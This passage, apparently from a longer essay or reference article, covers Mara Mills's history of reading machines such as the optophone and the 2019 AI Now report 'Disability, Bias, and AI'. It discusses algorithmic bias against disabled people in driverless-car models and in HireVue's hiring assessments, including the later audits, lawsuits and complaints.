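Mills herself connects reading machines to present technology. The optophone, which Edmund Fournier d'Albe of Birmingham University developed in 1913, turned print into musical notes. Five vertically stacked light detectors moved along a line of type, and each sounded its own note when it met black ink. A tall upright stroke produced a brief chord, and a hyphen produced a single held note. With practice, a blind reader could recognise letters by their tunes.

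In a 2015 post for the sound studies blog Sounding Out!, Mills writes that engineers kept designing optophones for blind people throughout the twentieth century, and that at least one model still had users. Some later versions used vibration, so that people read with their skin. Her account disputes the way histories usually present the optophone, as a dead end with few users.

In *Optophonic Reading* (2018), Mills, Tiffany Chan and Jentery Sayers show that blind readers helped to develop, design and market optophones. One of these readers, Mary Jameson, corresponded with the Veterans Administration in the United States in braille and on tape. In March 1971 Margaret Butow sent Jameson a taped letter that demonstrated the "visotoner", a miniature optophone from a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. Mills digitised the tape. Few such records survive, so Mills, Chan and Sayers also propose rebuilding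 optophones, using tools such as 3D modelling and laser cutters, to learn what reading with one involved. A replica can show what the machine made possible, though not what readers like Jameson gained from years of practice.

The user of an optophone has to recognise the letters, whereas a machine with optical character recognition (OCR) identifies each printed letter itself and can then pass the text to a speech synthesiser. Mills argues that both kinds of machine contributed to the way people now scan and digitise documents. A progress report by the engineer D. G. Kocher offers some support. Kocher was building a recognition machine for blind readers, partly to avoid the redundancy of machines that turned print directly into signals. The report cites d'Albe's optophone alongside a character-sensing system that other engineers had designed for different applications. Researchers on reading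 aids evidently followed both lines of work, though a citation does not establish how much either borrowed from the other.

The best-known reading machine is Ray Kurzweil's, from the 1970s. It was about the size of a washing machine and was marketed as the first OCR device that could turn print in different fonts into synthetic speech. Mills said in Actipedia's *Beyond Braille* that she and her collaborators wanted "an alternate story about how people have read" in the twentieth century, with a wider idea of reading. In that story, people had been reading by ear for decades before Kurzweil's machine.

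Its successors complicate the idea of assistive pretext. According to an account from the American Foundation for the Blind, the first useful automatic reading machines appeared only in 1989, once personal computers had enough memory. They were commercial OCR machines made for offices, with added features for blind users. The office market made them more affordable, as the curb-cut argument would predict, but according to the same account, their office origins also caused much of users' disappointment and frustration.

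Mills claims that the optophone's influence extends to scanning and digitisation. Scanned books have since been used to train language models, so a reader could trace that influence to the models too, but Mills's claim does not go that far. Mills's more recent writing on reading includes "Customizing Reading", a chapter in the 2023 collection *After Universal Design*.

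## The 2019 report "Disability, Bias, and AI"

Mills's historical studies mostly end well before present-day AI. She discussed the subject publicly on 28 March 2019, at a workshop held by the AI Now Institute, the NYU Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper et al., 2019) lists 30 participants, including disability scholars, computer scientists and staff from Microsoft and IBM. Mills and Sara Hendren of Olin College opened the discussion by explaining terms from disability studies, such as the medical and social models, to people from other fields.

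The "Crip Technoscience" issue of *Catalyst*, which Mills co-edited, came out the following month. The report draws on an article in that issue by Louise Hickman about the people who transcribe speech for Deaf audiences.

The AI Now Institute dates the report to 20 November 2019. It is separate from the *AI Now 2019 Report*, the institute's general annual survey, which followed in December. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, is listed first among the eleven authors, and the other ten appear in alphabetical order, so Mills's position does not indicate how much she wrote.

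Meredith Ringel Morris, one of the report's authors, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft lists the report among its own technical reports. "Disability, Bias, and AI" still criticizes the company, naming it with Amazon, Google and Facebook as sellers of AI services that mostly don't disclose who their buyers are.

### What the report credits to Mills

"Disability, Bias, and AI" credits a few points to Mills by name. She objects to the phrase "assistive technology", which in her view promotes a technical fix and ignores education, community support and social change. She also finds the word "user" inadequate. People can build an identity around a device, as self-advocacy groups of cochlear implant users have done. Others become a group because a technology excludes them, such as the varied people with a "print disability", who cannot read printed material.

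The report also adopts Mills's term "assistive pretext". It gives curb cuts as a classic example, which is an odd choice, since they still serve wheelchair users. AT&T's sound spectrograph, also taken from Mills, fits much better. But the report's version is harsher than hers. It states that AT&T "was not in fact invested in serving this population", whereas in Mills's account helping deaf people was one of the machine's original purposes.

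"Disability, Bias, and AI" then applies the idea to automatic lip-reading. Companies present it as a way for deaf or blind people to converse more easily, but the same software could let somebody follow a conversation from across a street. The argument is the joint work of all eleven authors, and the text does not show which parts Mills drafted.

### The backward wheelchair

By 2019 researchers had written a good deal about AI bias, meaning systematic errors or unfairness that affect some groups more than others, but they had focused mostly on race and gender. Whittaker and colleagues argue that disability raises problems beyond its omission from this work. An AI system learns what is typical from its data and judges new cases against it. Disabled people are often outliers, or far from typical, and Whittaker and colleagues think this puts them at risk even when the system works as its designers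 intended.

One example in the report comes from Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Toronto, who took part in the workshop. She tested models meant to guide driverless cars on footage of a friend who often propels her wheelchair backwards. Every model would have run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus that the models were immature and had not yet learned enough about wheelchairs. When she tested the improved versions, they made the same mistake with greater confidence. She presumed that the models had learned how the average wheelchair moves, and so predicted that her friend would go the other way.

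This is an anecdote, without the number of models or clips or any rate of error, and Treviranus was guessing at the cause. But her guess is plausible, and a little arithmetic shows why. Imagine 1,000 clips of wheelchair users, in which 990 people travel the way they face and ten travel backwards. A model's overall error is then

overall error = 0.99 × (error on forward clips) + 0.01 × (error on backward clips)

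A model that always predicts that people will travel in the direction they face gets every backward clip wrong, but its overall error is still only 1%. If the developers collect 100,000 clips in the same way, the proportions stay the same, and 99,000 clips now support the bad rule. The extra data makes the model more confident in its predictions without making it any safer for Treviranus's friend.

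"Disability, Bias, and AI" concludes that "no amount" of additional data can solve the problem. An engineer would reply that it depends on which data. Developers could film many more people travelling backwards. They could also count each existing backward clip 99 times, so that both terms in the equation carry a weight of one half. The bad rule would then have an error of 50%, and training would push the model towards a better cue, such as how the wheelchair moves from one frame to the next. Developers could also test forward and backward clips separately, which would show scores of 100% and 0% instead of a single average of 99%.

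So the claim in "Disability, Bias, and AI" is too strong as a general statement. It holds for more of the same data, but elsewhere the report warns that a system will miss wheelchair users if its training data leaves them out, which suggests some awareness of the problem. Still, the engineer's remedies have limits. Counting ten clips 99 times adds no new examples, and a model may memorise the ten. Somebody also has to know that people travel backwards in wheelchairs before anyone can film them or test for it, and Treviranus knew only because she had a friend who did.

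The authors also discuss a fatal crash, which is better documented but less clearly relevant to disability. In 2018 one of Uber's driverless cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the system had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The authors ask whether it would have had the same trouble classifying a wheelchair or a scooter, but they have no test to answer this.

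### Shifting categories and the cost of disclosure

Targeted data and testing by group both require someone to decide who belongs to the group. That is hard with disability because the term covers asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder as well as blindness and paralysis. Many conditions are rare or invisible, and some come and go within a day. Whittaker and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a "disabled" category to a dataset would represent disabled people well.

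"Disability, Bias, and AI" also questions how data is labelled. Workshop participants described companies that had clickworkers, people paid small sums for small online tasks, mark data as coming from disabled people on little more than a hunch. In another case, Stanford researchers tried out a video tool for detecting autism in Bangladesh after developing it with American children. The people who tagged the videos didn't speak the children's language. The resulting algorithms relied less on how the children talked and more on cues such as eye contact, and the report notes that nobody knew how this would affect the rate of misdiagnosis.

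Better labels would have to come from disabled people, and disclosing a disability can harm them. One workshop participant had been unable to buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. In the United States, where many people get health insurance through their jobs, disclosing a condition can put both the job and the insurance at risk. "Disability, Bias, and AI" mentions a French cooperative that collects data from its members to understand rare illnesses better, but describes the same openness as riskier in a country that does not guarantee healthcare.

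One research team had proposed diagnosing Parkinson's disease from the way a person moves a computer mouse. An early warning could be valuable to a patient who asked for it, but "Disability, Bias, and AI" raises the concern that a company could infer the diagnosis without asking.

Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting data about disability than the fact that the categories shift. Imperfect categories can still be useful in a test, and a developer can check how a car responds to someone moving backward without deciding who counts as disabled. But a hiring system needs to be fair to people whose disabilities it can't detect, and it shouldn't pressure them to disclose those disabilities.

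### HireVue and the successful worker

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video. In 2019 it also offered to score the applicants, using features such as speech patterns, tone of voice and facial movements. Large employers such as Goldman Sachs and Unilever worked with the company to build a model of a successful worker from employees they had already rewarded and promoted.

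That makes the employer's past choices the norm. If a firm has promoted few people with unusual speech or facial expressions, an applicant who has them will not resemble the employees it considers successful. Jim Fruchterman, who later attended the workshop, and Joan Mellea had written in 2018 that HireVue's method "massively discriminates" against many people whose disabilities affect the face or voice. Their examples included deafness, blindness and the effects of a stroke.

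Whittaker and colleagues add a more basic objection, that no scientific evidence connects facial features or tone of voice with competence at work. If a smile doesn't predict good work, training the system on more, and more varied, smiles will only spread its mistakes more evenly. The claim about additional data was too strong for the wheelchair, but it is much more convincing here because the fault is in what the system measures.

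HireVue had also sought to patent a way of detecting disability. A neural network would look for patterns common to videos of people who identify as disabled, then search for those patterns in new applicants. The inventors meant to reduce discrimination by adjusting the scores of applicants the software flagged. The authors object that this amounts to diagnosing applicants without their consent, and that an employer could use the result to reject them instead.

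The patent shows how awkward the engineer's remedies become in hiring. A company that wants to correct its scores for disability has to know who is disabled. Asking applicants puts them at risk, and so does guessing without their knowledge. Paid volunteers could solve part of the problem by taking the test under their own conditions, which would let the company measure its errors without identifying any real applicant. But the volunteers would probably not include people with many of the rarer disabilities.

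"Disability, Bias, and AI" also considers AI that may disable people. Amazon's warehouse software set how much work each person had to do, and a former safety manager there linked high injury rates to these targets. In a survey by a New York workplace safety group, 80% of workers at the Staten Island warehouse felt pressure to work faster and harder. The survey cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the job, but the example extends the social model of disability because the workplace may cause the impairment as well as the disability.

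### What happened to HireVue's system

HireVue said in a press release that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments early in 2020, because software had become so good at analysing language that the video added little (HireVue, 2021). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and it noted that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry (EPIC, 2021). Neither source mentions the AI Now report.

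HireVue's chief data scientist told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data had usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These are the company's own numbers, but they support the report's criticism, because applicants with unusual faces or voices had risked a lower score for almost no gain in accuracy.

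HireVue also published an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined only one assessment, for people early in their careers. According to Kahn, they recommended that the company look into how the system treats different accents.

A HireVue help page states that the company tests for bias by age, gender, ethnicity and any other demographic data it has, which helps disabled applicants only if they have disclosed their disability. HireVue (2023) also announced a further audit to meet proposed New York City rules, but listed only race, gender and combinations of the two as the groups covered.

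Applicants in Illinois sued HireVue over their biometric data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026), three of them dropped a federal case in January 2026, two months after the judge refused to dismiss it. A state court gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement in June. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) reports that HireVue denies breaking the law and that it had retired the disputed models entirely by February 2023. The settlement is about consent and does not address whether the scores were fair to disabled people.

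By December 2025 HireVue's scored interviews worked from text. According to HireVue (2025), one AI system transcribes the applicant's answers, and a language model turns the words into numbers. Another model uses those numbers to predict the rating an expert evaluator would give. Employers then see the applicants ranked in tiers. Using text is an improvement for somebody whose face moves unusually after a stroke. For many deaf speakers, the problem is now the transcript, because a good answer can get a poor score if the software transcribes it incorrectly.

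In March 2025, Public Justice (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed a complaint about this problem with the state of Colorado and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked in customer service at the software company Intuit, which turned her down for a promotion after a HireVue interview. According to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025), she alleged that the tool lacked subtitles for some of the spoken questions and instructions and could not accurately turn her speech into text. HR Dive reports that she had asked for captions made by a human. In an account for the ACLU of Oklahoma, she says she received feedback advising her to practise active listening. These are allegations, and one person's case cannot show how often such a system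 fails deaf applicants.

D.K.'s request for human captions recalls Hickman's article on Communication Access Real-time Translation, in which an operator types out speech for a Deaf person as it happens. A good operator gets to know the client and builds a dictionary of the terms the client needs. Whittaker and colleagues cite the article against the idea that software can simply replace the operator.

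The report's criticism of Ava, an app that turns conversation into text for deaf people, is less persuasive. It objects that the app treats deafness as an obstacle to communication, when many Deaf people see themselves as a linguistic minority whom hearing people could meet halfway by learning to sign. But the report defends human captioning, which also turns speech into text. Someone in D.K.'s position needs captions that are available and accurate.

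The dispute over hiring tests has since spread to other firms. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test asks applicants to match pictures of facial expressions with emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. This could happen without any software reading the applicant's face. The weak point of both Emotify and HireVue's older system is the assumption that the skill being scored matters for the job.

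AI also helps many disabled people, but the 2019 report discusses these benefits less than the harms. In research by the American Foundation for the Blind, disabled participants praised AI for making them more efficient and independent. Some blind and low-vision participants still asked sighted people to check AI's image descriptions, and participants with and without disabilities worried about data breaches. The foundation's white paper *The AI Quagmire* (2026) has separate chapters on benefits and harms.

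### Reception and Mills's later statements

Elizabeth Warren, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, soon cited the report in her disability rights plan, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Disability, Bias, and AI*. This is modest evidence of influence, though candidates rarely cite reports by historians and computer scientists in their campaign plans.

In *Disability, Bias, and AI (Research Summary)* (2021), Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised the report for people who build AI systems. He singled out its criticism of the phrase "assistive technology" and credited its authors with concrete recommendations. That credit is generous, because they mostly ask questions and state that better engineering alone will not answer them. An engineer who accepted the whole argument would learn to involve disabled people from the start, but would find little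 on how to build or test a particular system. The Zero Project, which works on disability inclusion, lists the report in its online library on equitable AI.

Mills discussed the subject again with Whittaker and Hendren on 19 December 2020, in the 51-minute TechCrunch podcast episode *Artificial intelligence and disability* (2020). This is her latest known public discussion of AI. No later statement by her on generative AI, automatic captions or AI safety is known, so her known views on AI come from the report and the podcast, both of which predate ChatGPT.
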